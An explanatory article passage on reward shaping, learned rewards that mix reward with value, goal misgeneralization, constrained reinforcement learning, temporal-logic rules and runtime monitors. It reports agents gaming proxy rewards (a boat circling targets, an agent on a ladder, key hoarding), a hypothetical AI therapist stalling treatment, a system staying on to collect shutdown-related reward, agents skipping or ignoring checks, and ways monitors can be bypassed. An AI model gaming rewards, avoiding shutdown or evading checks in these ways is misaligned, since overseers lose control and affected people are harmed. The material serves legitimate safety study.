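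|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | *Door Key* | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | *Door Key* | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | *Door Key* | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | *KeyCorridor* | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | *KeyCorridor* | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | *KeyCorridor* | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With ten seeds per row and such variable results, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from revision. It does suggest that giving the model clear advice before it writes anything, including a warning against rewards that accumulate, can achieve much of what trial and error did in the first experiment.

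## What happens when an agent pursues a sub-step for its own sake?

An agent given a plain bonus for picking up a key may never open the door. This can also happen without a bonus. An agent that learns its reward from people who want the key only to open the door may learn a reward for the key itself, and an agent with an entirely correct reward may still learn to pursue keys for their own sake.

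### A small reward for the means

One might expect a little misplaced reward to be harmless, since an agent that earns something for useful steps should act much as a person would. Marklund and colleagues prove that this is false for a task with three states:

| State | True reward per step | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | The agent waits, or tries to move on and succeeds with probability ε |
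| Intermediate | −1 | The agent stays, or moves on to the goal |
| Goal | M | The agent returns to the common state |

The task never ends, so the researchers compare policies by their average reward per step. Suppose M is 20 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. The round trip takes 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, an average of 0.186 per step. The worst policy is to enter the intermediate state and stay there, which earns −1 at every step.

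Now suppose the agent trains on a proxy reward that is correct except in the intermediate state, where it is *x* instead of −1. Staying there earns *x* per step, and the round trip averages (*x* + 20) ÷ 102 per step, so staying is better whenever *x* exceeds 20 ÷ 101, or about 0.198. A proxy reward of 0.2, a hundredth of the reward at the goal, makes it optimal to stop one step short of the goal forever. The agent's true average reward is then −1 per step. The reward at the goal is much larger, but the agent can collect it only once in about 102 steps, while the 0.2 is available at every step.

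If the agent could leave the common state after an average of two steps instead of 100, the limit for *x* would rise from 0.198 to 6.67. So a mistake in the reward that is harmless in one environment can be ruinous in another.

Marklund and colleagues are interested in a particular source of the mistake, which they call conflation. A proxy reward conflates reward and value if it equals

(1 − β) × reward + β × value,

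apart from a change of scale or an added constant. The weight β is greater than 0 and at most 1. Because the task never ends, the value of a state here means how far the total future reward from that state is expected to exceed the long-run average. If the common state has a value of 0, the intermediate state has a value of 18.63 and the goal 19.81. The intermediate state has a high value because the goal is one step away, even though being there costs 1.

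| Weight on value (β) | Proxy reward, intermediate state | Proxy reward, goal | Average proxy reward, round trip | Average proxy reward, staying in the intermediate state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 0.19 | −1 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 19.99 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 19.98 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 18.63 | 19.81 | 0.38 | 18.63 |

With these numbers, staying becomes the best policy at a weight of about 0.06. The paper's first theorem generalises this result. For any fixed minimum weight above zero, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward earns a true average of −1 when M is large enough and ε is small enough. For a weight of 0.1, the proof requires M above 900 and ε below 0.033. The failure at M = 20 shows that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

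The theorem covers only this three-state task. Marklund and colleagues expect the same trouble in any environment with two properties, although they leave a general proof to later work:

- Some states give a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

The key-and-door task resembles such an environment, because the agent can enter the room only once but can hold the key indefinitely. The same values would be harmless as potentials in potential-based shaping, where the agent loses a state's potential when it leaves that state.

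### Why rewards learned from people contain value

Designers who find a reward hard to write often have a program learn it from human choices. In a common method, which Marklund and colleagues trace to Christiano and colleagues (2017), people watch pairs of short clips of an agent and choose the better clip in each pair. The method assumes that a choice depends only on the total reward within each clip, and that people choose a clip whose total is higher by *d* with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*d*)). The program then searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely.

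People also consider what will happen after a clip ends. Suppose two one-step clips start outside the locked room. In one the agent picks up the key, and in the other it waits. Neither clip contains a reward, but most people would choose the one with the key because it brings the agent closer to getting into the room. The program can fit this choice only by assigning a higher reward to having the key.

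Marklund and colleagues analyse this with a model in which people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of its last state. They consider one-step clips that start in the same state, with unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states. The learned reward then equals the value plus a constant (last row of the table above). When ε is 0.01, this proxy produces the worst policy whenever M exceeds about 1.01.

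Longer clips contain more of the actual reward, so the program learns a mixture of reward and value. The proof also assumes that people know the true value of every state, and its model of human choice is plausible but not established. The proof is good evidence that the standard assumption can fail badly, but designers can't use it to work out how much value a particular learned reward contains.

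Feedback on single actions causes a related problem. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Ho and colleagues (2015), who found that people often base feedback on how an action compares with the best one available. If a program treats these judgements as rewards, the agent may have an incentive to remain in states that earn nothing.

Knox and colleagues (2024) studied one such comparative learned reward, the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the value of the best action. In the key-and-door task, the exact advantages equal the rewards from potential-based shaping with the true values as potentials, so they also leave the best policies unchanged. But agents trained on learned approximations did poorly in several tasks, so even this safer reward depends on accurate learning.

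A program could instead model both parts of a choice and try to separate the reward from the value. Marklund and colleagues think future systems may do this but doubt the separation can be perfect. In their three-state task, a small remaining error is enough to cause the failure.

### The ladder and the boat

Researchers saw agents get stuck this way before anyone analysed the conditions for it. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent must climb a ladder to reach a key and complete the level. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. According to Marklund and colleagues, the agent could earn the reward for completing the level only once, because doing so ended the game, but it could collect the learned reward on the ladder at every step.

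The same study included *Private Eye*, in which the agent has to jump up to a window to catch a suspect. Instead, the agent moved left and right below the window, which gave it learned reward but no points. Sometimes it jumped and missed. Marklund and colleagues treat these misses as a separate problem, because they suggest that the agent also received learned reward for nearly catching the suspect.

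The best-known case with a hand-written reward is a boat-racing game that Amodei and Clark described in 2016. The designers wanted the boat to finish laps quickly and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without completing a lap.

These agents were easy to catch because anyone watching could tell they were stuck. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical case that would be harder to notice, an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking a patient to resist a compulsion, such as handwashing, for perhaps a minute, then builds up to longer periods. If the therapist's reward were based on choices between transcripts of professional sessions, it would probably be high for these short exercises. A cured patient leaves and provides no further reward. The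 policy that maximizes this proxy reward might therefore be to repeat the one-minute exercise and never lengthen it, although each session would look like sound treatment.

A provider could correct this fault once it came to light, but the corrected system might then settle on a different intermediate step.

The idea has also been applied to shutting a system down. Suppose people want an AI system to switch itself off, and its learned reward is high for steps that lead towards this. The system can then earn more reward by taking such steps forever and staying on. AI safety researchers usually worry that a system will avoid shutdown because staying on helps it reach some other goal. In this case, it would stay on to keep collecting reward for preparing to shut down.

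### Correct reward, wrong goal

An agent can also pursue keys when its reward is entirely correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a maze game called *Keys and Chests*. The agent picks up any key it reaches. If it has at least one key when it reaches a chest, it opens the chest and uses up one key. It earns a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for keys.

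During training, the mazes contained twice as many chests as keys. Every key could therefore open a chest, and an agent that looked for keys and visited some chests along the way did well. The researchers then reversed the ratio, so that half the keys were useless. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which earned no additional reward and delayed the reward for the chest. The game displays collected keys in a corner of the screen, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of a run trying to reach those displayed keys instead of opening the remaining chests.

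Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent remains skilful in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its reward expresses. It still moves competently through a maze, for example, where an agent that had lost its skills might get stuck or bump into walls. They point out that the skilled agent may be more dangerous than the one that lost its skills, because it can use its skills to reach very bad states.

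An agent learns to pursue a sub-step for its own sake only if its training is varied enough to teach skills that carry over to new situations. There must also be a proxy, such as collecting keys, that correlates with the real goal in training but not later. An agent is more likely to learn the proxy if it is simpler than the real goal or provides more frequent feedback. In *Keys and Chests*, the agent needs a key to open each chest, so success at collecting keys comes sooner and is easier to learn from.

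The values from the key-and-door task suggest another explanation for the hoarding. In training, an extra key almost always let the agent open another chest, so a high value for every key was accurate. With three chests left and three keys in hand, a fourth key is worth nothing, but an agent that has learned that keys are valuable without learning what they are for has no reason to stop at three. This explanation fits the behaviour but is hard to confirm, since other learned goals could produce the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues accept this limit and claim only that a plausible wrong goal exists. Their main account of *Keys and Chests* describes the hoarding but doesn't state how often it occurred.

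A designer can tell this failure apart from a faulty reward by checking how the agent scores on its training reward. The boat that circles its targets scores highly, so its reward must be wrong. Changing the reward for chests would not address the cause of key hoarding, because the agent that hoards keys already scores poorly.

Langosco and colleagues compare the key-hoarding agent with humans. Evolution selects for reproduction, but people generally care more about proxies for it, such as food and love, than about the number of their descendants. The paper also cites Singh and colleagues (2010), who found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward if they train on a proxy. Pursuing keys for their own sake may therefore help an agent that would otherwise learn too slowly, as long as keys continue to lead to chests.

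### Looking for the levels that expose the wrong goal

Varied training can help if it includes situations where the proxy and the real goal conflict. In *CoinRun*, another game that Langosco and colleagues used, the agent runs through a level to collect a coin. When the coin was always at the right-hand end in training, the agent learned to run to the end and often ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

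A designer who doesn't know the proxy in advance cannot add such levels by hand. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the training program search for them using regret, the best reward an agent could earn on a level minus the reward it does earn. Ordinary training seeks the highest average reward over a fixed mix of levels, whereas minimax-regret training seeks the policy with the smallest regret when an adversary picks the worst levels for it.

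Suppose the best total reward on every level is 1, and hoarding keys lowers it to 0.5 on levels with more keys than chests. If these make up 1% of the training levels, hoarding reduces the average reward by only 0.005. Training never finds exactly the best policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average, it could easily produce a policy that hoards keys. An adversary would show this policy only levels with more keys than chests. The policy's regret, the gap between the best reward and its own, would then be 0.5, far too large to fall within the 0.01 tolerance.

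Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that fully pursues the proxy can count as nearly optimal if the share of revealing levels is no larger than the error that training tolerates. They also prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum is within the same margin of the best average reward on any mix of the same levels, including the mix it encounters after training. This guarantee assumes that the adversary always finds the worst levels, and it weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short.

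An adversary that looked for low reward instead of high regret would be less useful because it could pick mazes that no agent can solve, where a hoarder would do no worse than any other agent. Regret on an unsolvable maze is 0, so an adversary looking for high regret gains nothing by choosing one.

The researchers tested the idea on three maze games, one of them a version of *Keys and Chests*. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and revealing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of revealing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with separate runs at 0% and 100%. They then tested the agents only on revealing levels.

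With ordinary training, agents hoarded keys until about 10% of levels were revealing. The strongest regret-based method, ACCEL, stores high-regret levels, trains the agent on them, and edits copies of them to find more. When ACCEL could calculate each level's best possible reward exactly, agents avoided the wrong goal at every nonzero share of revealing levels tested, including 1 in 100,000.

Designers usually can't calculate the best possible reward, so the researchers also tried a practical estimate, the highest reward the agent had earned on the level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in *Keys and Chests*. In a level with few chests, the agent rarely earns a high reward by chance, so the estimate is too low. A level on which the agent does badly may then appear to have little regret, which leads ACCEL to copy the wrong levels. The estimate worked better in a simpler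 maze game in which a mouse looks for cheese. All the regret-based methods worked in that game when 1% of levels were revealing, while ordinary training needed about 10%.

These results support searching for revealing levels as a remedy, but for now the search's success in multi-step tasks depends on information that a designer seldom has. The edits in the main experiments never turned an ordinary level into a revealing one, so the adversary needed at least a few revealing levels to start from. With edits that could create revealing levels, ACCEL prevented the failure even when the original mix contained none.

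The method also requires a correct reward, especially on unusual levels. It would not help in the three-state task, where the faulty reward makes staying in the intermediate state the best policy. An agent that stays there has a regret of 0 under that reward, so an adversary would find nothing to correct.

### A useless key and a language model

A language-model agent may encounter a key in a game it never trained on. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B behaves in small mazes with keys. The model received the complete maze as text, chose one move at a time, and was told to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It picked up a key automatically when it entered the key's square, and a locked door opened when the model stood next to it with the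 key.

In one set of mazes, a door blocked the way to the goal, so the agent needed the key. In another set, the researchers removed the door but left the key. They collected 100 runs for each set.

| Measure | Key needed | Key useless |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% |
| Moves that were optimal | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| Runs in which the agent picked up the key | 100% | 17% |
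| Non-optimal moves that went towards the key | not measured | 75% |

The model handled the necessary sub-step almost perfectly. The useless key seems to have distracted it somewhat, but non-optimal moves towards the key made up only about 2% of all moves. Fewer than 3% of moves were non-optimal overall.

Neither the 17% nor the 75% has a baseline from the same mazes without a key. An agent that ignored the key would still sometimes enter the key's square, and some of its mistakes would take it closer to the key. In an open part of a maze, one or two of the four possible moves lead towards any given square. If the key is off the shortest route, a larger share of the wrong moves will lead towards it. The 75% could therefore reflect a strong attraction to the key, a weak one or mostly the maze's layout.

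A third test did include a control. Arghal and colleagues built mazes with two equally short routes, put a useless key on one of them, and compared the results with otherwise identical mazes that had no key. The agent reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it. With about 100 pairs of runs, that difference is about four runs and could easily be chance. The share of optimal moves was slightly higher with the key (76.0%) than without it (74.3%).

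The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of these runs. An agent with no preference between the routes would do so about half the time, so this is the best sign of a real attraction to the key. But the researchers do not report how often the agent took the same route when the key was absent, and it may have favoured that side anyway. They also found that paths with and without the key overlapped by only about 66% on average, but two runs through the same maze would also differ because the model chooses its moves partly at random.

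Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the stated goal. A simpler explanation is that the model was following its instructions. The instructions for every maze, including those without a door, described keys and doors and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. The model also ran at low reasoning effort, so it may have followed this advice without checking whether there was a door. A test that left keys out of the instructions, with matched mazes as a control, could separate the two explanations.

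### Limits that come with an instrumental goal

Agents that hoard keys or stay on a ladder treat a means as an end. Some AI safety researchers argue that a goal an agent truly holds as a means is safer than one it holds for its own sake.

A cook who cares only about baking one chocolate cake doesn't mind if the oven melts once the cake is finished. Before that, the cook has to go out for cocoa powder, which will be of no use if the cook ruins the oven or breaks the eggs in the rush to leave. Because the cook wants the cocoa only for the cake, the errand comes with limits that nobody has to write down. A cook who wanted cocoa for its own sake would have no reason to protect the oven.

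A partial-order planner behaves like the careful cook. Baking needs a working oven, so the plan's causal links rule out any way of fetching the cocoa that would destroy the oven before baking. For an agent that plans with a complete model and a fixed final goal, these limits on how it pursues sub-steps follow from the goal.

The argument's next example is a restaurant, where each dish is a means to the success of the business. The chefs don't know what customers will order tomorrow, so each has a reason to avoid wasting ingredients that another dish may need. They share the kitchen, so each also has a reason to put things where the others will find them and to make their own actions clear. Clean plates and free counter space help with almost every dish. A chef who wanted only to bake one cake might use all the plates and space, while a chef who bakes it for the restaurant would leave enough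 for colleagues.

The researchers then propose an AI system with no final goal at all, only goals of this limited kind. If nearly all goals call for the same limits, such as leaving shared resources usable, the system could respect them without knowing what anyone ultimately wants. It would be corrigible, meaning it would not resist people who tried to correct it or switch it off.

The main objection is that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed. Their limits protect plans that serve this shared goal, but give them no reason to spare a stranger in another city. A system without a final goal might gather whatever is useful for most purposes, such as energy, computers and robots, and defend it against people who wanted it for something else. The proposal's defenders answer that taking everything would interfere with many other plans, so the common limits would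 forbid it. This answer holds only if such limits exist and the system applies them to everyone's plans, which neither side has proved or tested.

Critics also doubt that fixed limits can replace a final goal. A cook with a final goal can check each action against it, for example by asking whether the cake is still possible. A system without one has to rely on general rules, such as keeping its actions reversible. Loose rules would leave loopholes, but strict ones could prevent the system from doing anything useful. A strict rule might forbid closing a restaurant for renovation because that stops every chef's work for weeks, even though it may be the best thing for the business.

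The cake example shows that when an agent derives its plans from a final goal, that goal can limit how it pursues a sub-step. It doesn't show that training produces such agents, and the hoarding in *Keys and Chests* is evidence that training sometimes doesn't. The objection about strangers applies even to an agent that plans perfectly. For example, an agent whose only final goal is to get a refund paid has a reason to keep the payment system working, but no reason to check the customer's identity.

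## How can a step be made mandatory instead of rewarded?

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so it cannot make that policy include an identity check that lowers the agent's total reward. To require the check, a designer has to change the agent's objective or impose the check as a hard constraint, which every acceptable run must meet regardless of how much reward is lost.

### The price of an optional check

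Suppose each check lowers the agent's reward by 1 and, in 4% of cases, prevents a loss of 20 to an impostor. The check then saves 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 on average, so an agent that maximises reward skips it and gains an average of 0.2 per refund. The company may still have good reason to require the check, perhaps because the law does, or because the figure of 20 leaves out the harm to the customer whose money the impostor took.

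The obvious remedy is to penalize the agent for paying without a check. If the company detects every skipped check, skipping costs 0.8 plus the penalty and checking costs 1, so any penalty above 0.2 is enough. If it detects only a share *q* of skipped checks, the expected penalty is *q* times the full penalty, so the full penalty must exceed 0.2 ÷ *q*.

| Share of skipped checks detected | Penalty must exceed |
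|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 2 |
| 1% | 20 |

These thresholds also assume that every check costs the same. If a customer is hard to reach and the check costs 5, skipping it saves 4.2, so an agent that is certain to be penalized 0.3 will still skip it. The designer has to set the penalty high enough to deter skipping even when the check has the highest cost the agent will meet.

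### A limit on expected violations

A designer can instead set a limit on violations and let the training program find the penalty. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits to Altman (1999). Each transition has a cost as well as a reward. Here the cost is 1 for a refund without a check and 0 for everything else. The problem is to find the policy π that solves

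maximise *J*ᵣ(π) subject to *J*_c(π) ≤ *d*,

where *J*ᵣ is the expected total reward, *J*_c is the expected total cost and *d* is the limit.

A common method turns this into an ordinary learning problem by maximising *J*ᵣ − λ(*J*_c − *d*). The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, works as a penalty for each violation. The program improves the policy under the current λ, measures the violations, and then updates

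λ ← max(0, λ + η(*J*_c − *d*)),

where η is a step size. The penalty rises while violations exceed the limit and falls while they are below it.

In the refund example, suppose the limit is one skipped check per hundred refunds, so *d* is 0.01 per refund. Suppose also that η is 0.1, the company detects every skip, and the agent adapts fully in each round.

| Round | λ | What the agent does | Skipped checks per refund | Change in λ |
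|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Skips every check | 1 | +0.099 |
| 2 | 0.099 | Skips every check | 1 | +0.099 |
| 3 | 0.198 | Skips every check | 1 | +0.099 |
| 4 | 0.297 | Makes every check | 0 | −0.001 |

The program has set the penalty λ above 0.2 without anyone working out that threshold. But λ then falls by 0.001 per round, and after about a hundred rounds it drops below 0.2. The agent skips every check for a whole round, λ jumps back up, and the cycle repeats. In the long run the agent skips 1% of checks, as specified, but all the skips occur in isolated rounds between long stretches of perfect compliance.

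A limit on an average therefore permits individual violations and lets the agent choose where they occur. If some checks cost more than others, the agent gains most by skipping the most expensive ones, which may well be the checks on the most suspicious customers.

The cycling happens because no fixed penalty produces a skip rate of exactly 1%. Below 0.2 the agent always skips, above 0.2 it never does, and at 0.2 it is indifferent. Here a designer can stop training while λ is above 0.2 and keep the agent that always checks, but stopping at a chosen λ doesn't work for every task. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. If one region has the higher weight in the reward, the agent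 never visits the other, and if the weights are equal, it has no reason to visit both.

Their solution is to train the agent to act well under any multipliers, then keep updating the multipliers while it is in use. They prove that, in the long run, the agent meets every requirement with probability 1 and earns close to the best possible reward. The proof assumes that some policy can meet each requirement with room to spare. A limit of zero skipped checks leaves no room, because an agent cannot skip fewer than zero, so the guarantee does not cover a strictly mandatory step.

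In principle, a limit of zero rules out every violation, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are all zero. But *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) notes that this method can violate the constraints while the agent is still learning, which matters if the agent learns on real customers. According to *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), an expected cost is also an average over all runs, so it is a poor guide to what caused a violation. That paper adds the cost so far to the agent's state and penalises each run that goes over the limit.

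Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) compared constraints with penalties in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated house with a heat pump. The controller had to use as little energy as possible while keeping the temperature within bounds. They tested twelve penalty weights from 0.02 to 2 against learners that adjusted a multiplier and a planner whose penalty weight was 1,000. As the weight grew, the penalised controllers behaved more like the constrained ones. Even at a weight of 2, though, the constrained versions used more energy and violated the bounds less. The choice between penalty and constraint changed energy use by 7% to 33%, while the three algorithms differed by at most 2% at a weight of 2.

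The percentages do not carry over to refunds, because a temperature can be slightly out of bounds, whereas an agent either makes a check or doesn't. The experiment still supports treating the multiplier as a penalty that the program adjusts. It also shows that a hard constraint can be impossible to satisfy. Some runs started outside the temperature bounds, and the house had no cooling, so no controller could comply at every step. A refund rule must likewise cover the case where the customer cannot complete the check, usually by forbidding the agent to pay.

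### Rules about the order of events

So far the cost of a violation has been a number that someone supplies. Whether a refund violates the rule depends on what happened earlier in the run, so the designer also needs a way to describe an order of events. Linear temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for time:

- **G** φ means that φ is true at every step from now on.
- **F** φ means that φ is true now or at some later step.
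- φ **W** ψ means that φ stays true until ψ becomes true, or forever if ψ never does.

The rule "no refund before verification" is then (not refund) **W** verified. A program can check it with a two-state automaton, a machine that reads the events of a run one by one and stores only its current state.

| Automaton state | Identity verified | Refund paid | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Move to Verified | Violation | Stay |
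| Verified | Stay | Stay | Stay |

To use the rule in planning or learning, the designer pairs each state of the environment with each state of the automaton. The combined system is called the product. With a two-state automaton, a refund system with 500 states becomes a product with 1,000. An agent can observe the combined state, which records whether it has verified the customer even if the refund system does not. A planner can then delete the refund action from every unverified state, or the designer can penalize a learner for taking it there.

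This automaton covers only one customer. If the agent moves on to the next customer without resetting the automaton, a single check permits every later refund. An agent that deals with ten customers at once needs a separate record for each, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations.

A similar machine can also supply the reward. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a reward machine as a finite set of states with one rule for moving between them and another for setting the reward in each. In one example, a robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in one state and moves to a second when the robot gets the coffee. Reaching the office in the second state earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. Stepping on a decoration ends the run with no reward.

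For refunds, the machine would end the run with a reward of 0 if the agent paid before verification and 1 if it paid after. With a discount factor of 0.9, paying at once is now worth 0 and checking first is worth 0.9. When the agent was rewarded just for the money arriving, paying at once was worth 1 and checking first was worth 0.9. The check itself still earns nothing, but the agent now needs it to get the reward, just as it needs the key to enter the room.

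The agent has to observe the machine's state as well as the environment's. Otherwise, paying the same refund would sometimes earn a reward of 1 and sometimes 0, for no reason the agent could detect. Toro Icarte and colleagues also give the agent the machine's complete rules, and their experiments show that it then learns from fewer attempts. The agent can use the rules to work out what reward a single experience would have earned in every state of the machine, so paying a refund before the check also teaches it what reward the same refund would have earned after the check.

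Reward machines have a finite memory, so they cannot keep a count that grows without limit. They also depend on the program that detects the events. If that program reports "identity verified" whenever a customer types a name, the agent will learn to ask only for a name.

### Hard constraints and preferences in a planner

Designers can write such rules for symbolic planners in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard language of the planning competitions. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) extended PDDL with trajectory constraints, which apply to a plan's whole sequence of states. A designer can include these constraints in the general description of the domain, and Gerevini and Long mention operating procedures as one use.

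The condition for the refund rule is called sometime-before. Under the definition in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (2025), a sequence of states satisfies sometime-before(φ, ψ) if every state in which φ is true comes after a state in which ψ is true. If φ is "refund paid" and ψ is "identity checked", every valid plan that pays a refund must check identity first. *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (2017) points out that the condition also reduces the search, because the planner can discard a partial plan as soon as it pays a refund without an earlier check.

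Many planners cannot handle such conditions directly, so a separate program first translates the task into an equivalent one without them. For the refund rule, the translation can make completing the check a precondition of paying the refund.

The same condition can be a preference instead. A planner treats a preference as satisfied when it decides whether a plan is valid, so breaking one never rules a plan out. Each broken preference adds a weighted penalty to the plan's score, which the planner tries to minimize. If doing a check adds 1 to the score and skipping it adds 0.5, the plan with the lowest score skips the check.

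The wording of a preference can matter as much as its weight. Gerevini and Long give the example of tourists who should each visit Paris. If one preference covers all the tourists, the planner counts one violation however many of them miss the city. If each tourist has a separate preference, it counts one violation for each tourist who misses it. Suppose an agent has 50 refunds to pay, and the planner minimizes a score to which each check adds 1 and each violation adds 10. With one preference covering all the refunds, checking every refund scores 50 and checking none scores 10, so the planner skips all the checks. With 50 separate preferences, checking none scores 500, so the planner includes every check.

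It may be impossible to find a weight that always puts a rule first, because the weight must exceed any saving that the planner could make by breaking the rule. Gerevini and Long suggest a formula for the case where the competing cost is the plan's duration *T*:

(number of violations) + (1 − 1/*T*).

If *T* is at least 1, the second part always stays below 1. A compliant plan that takes 1,000 units of time scores 0.999, which still beats the score of 1 for a plan that takes 1 unit but breaks the rule. The preference therefore takes priority as firmly as a hard constraint would, but the planner can still return a plan when compliance is impossible.

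Hard constraints can make a plan much longer. *LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes a grid task in which an agent reaches a red ball in 4 actions. The shortest plan grows to 14 actions when three constraints are added, one of which forbids unlocking the nearest door. A symbolic planner finds this plan and guarantees that it obeys every constraint.

Writing the same constraints into a language model's instructions gives no such guarantee. Mantenoglou and colleagues tested this with block-stacking tasks. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, found a shortest valid plan for 76% of tasks with one constraint, 30% with three and none with ten. Tasks with more constraints also required longer plans, which partly explains the decline.

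### What a monitor can enforce

A designer who cannot rely on the agent's plan or training can put a monitor between the agent and its tools. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed monitors that observe each step a program is about to take and stop the program if that step would break a rule. The monitor runs an automaton like the one for refunds and halts the program if the automaton has no transition for the next step.

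Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that forbid something bad from happening. By definition, every violation of such a rule becomes final at a particular step. "No refund before verification" is a safety property because a run violates it the moment it issues an unverified refund, and nothing later can undo the violation. The monitor can therefore enforce the rule by blocking any unverified refund.

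A rule might instead require the agent to eventually file a report. However many steps pass without a report, the agent could still file one next, so no step definitely breaks the rule. Blocking the agent wouldn't help either, because a stopped agent doesn't file reports. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has received a payment. A monitor can forbid every action except delivering the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

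Even with a deadline, the monitor cannot make the agent write the report. If the report is due within ten actions, the monitor can allow nine and then refuse everything except the report. This prevents the agent from exceeding the deadline, but the agent may stop there with the report unwritten. If the report is due within ten minutes, the monitor cannot even prevent the agent from exceeding the deadline, because time passes whether or not the agent acts.

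Monitors for language-model agents have the same limit. The rule checker in *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) can block an action that comes too early, but it checks rules about what must eventually happen only after the run ends. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) lists omitted steps among the errors that remain when a gate refuses every forbidden action.

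Designers can make a step mandatory by attaching it to something the agent is already trying to do. If the agent earns its reward by closing a case, and the monitor won't close the case without a report, the agent must file the report to earn the reward. This works only if the agent is still trying to close the case. Designers can also let the monitor file the report itself, which is practical for a standard form but not for a report that requires the agent's judgement.

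Even for safety properties, Schneider's result depends on how the designer builds the monitor. The monitor must observe every route to the forbidden outcome. If it covers only the refund command, it will miss an agent that issues store credit or asks a colleague to transfer the money. It must also be able to block the forbidden action, and the agent must not be able to alter the monitor's record of who has been verified.

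### Obeying the rule without doing the job

An agent can satisfy the rule that verification must come before a refund by refusing every refund. Any plan that pays no refund satisfies a sometime-before constraint in the same way. Schneider notes that a monitor can always enforce a rule by enforcing a stricter one. At the extreme, a monitor that forbids everything enforces every safety property but makes the system useless.

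A heavy penalty can push a learning agent towards the same result. Suppose resolving a customer's request earns 0.9, ignoring it earns 0, and the check still subtracts 1. Resolving the request with a check is then worth −0.1. Without the check, it is worth 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 before any penalty, and a penalty of 5 lowers that to −4.9. The best policy is then to ignore every customer, and a larger penalty will not change that. The designer has to make a properly handled request earn more than the 1 that the check subtracts, or require that every request receive an answer.

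An agent can also obey the rule by running the check and ignoring the result. If the automaton moves to Verified whenever the agent runs a check, the agent can run one, learn that the customer is an impostor, and pay the refund anyway. An agent that bears the loss of 20 has no reason to do this. But an agent that earns 1 for every refund paid and loses nothing to fraud does better by paying, since the check has already satisfied the rule.

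The automaton should therefore respond to the result of the check, and it needs a third state for failure.

| Automaton state | Check passed | Check failed | Refund paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Move to Verified | Move to Refused | Violation |
| Verified | Stay | Move to Refused | Stay |
| Refused | Stay | Stay | Violation |

Without the Refused state, a failed check would leave the agent in Unverified, free to try again. If an impostor has a 5% chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent, twenty attempts give a 64% chance of at least one pass. Honest customers can also fail by mistyping their details, so the Refused state needs an exit that the agent does not control, such as a staff review.

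## How do language-model agents keep track of prerequisites?

A monitor can block an early refund because it keeps its own record of which customers have passed the identity check. The language model that proposes the refund has no such record unless a designer supplies one. Each time the model chooses an action, it has to work out from text which steps are finished and which must come next.

In an agent's loop, the model reads the trace and writes the next action, which ordinary software then executes. The loop handles a prerequisite like any other text, so the prerequisite's effect depends on where the designer puts it.

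### Six places for a prerequisite

| Place | What makes the prerequisite take effect | How the agent can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's learned knowledge | Similar texts in training included the step, so the model tends to write it | The rule is new, or specific to one company |
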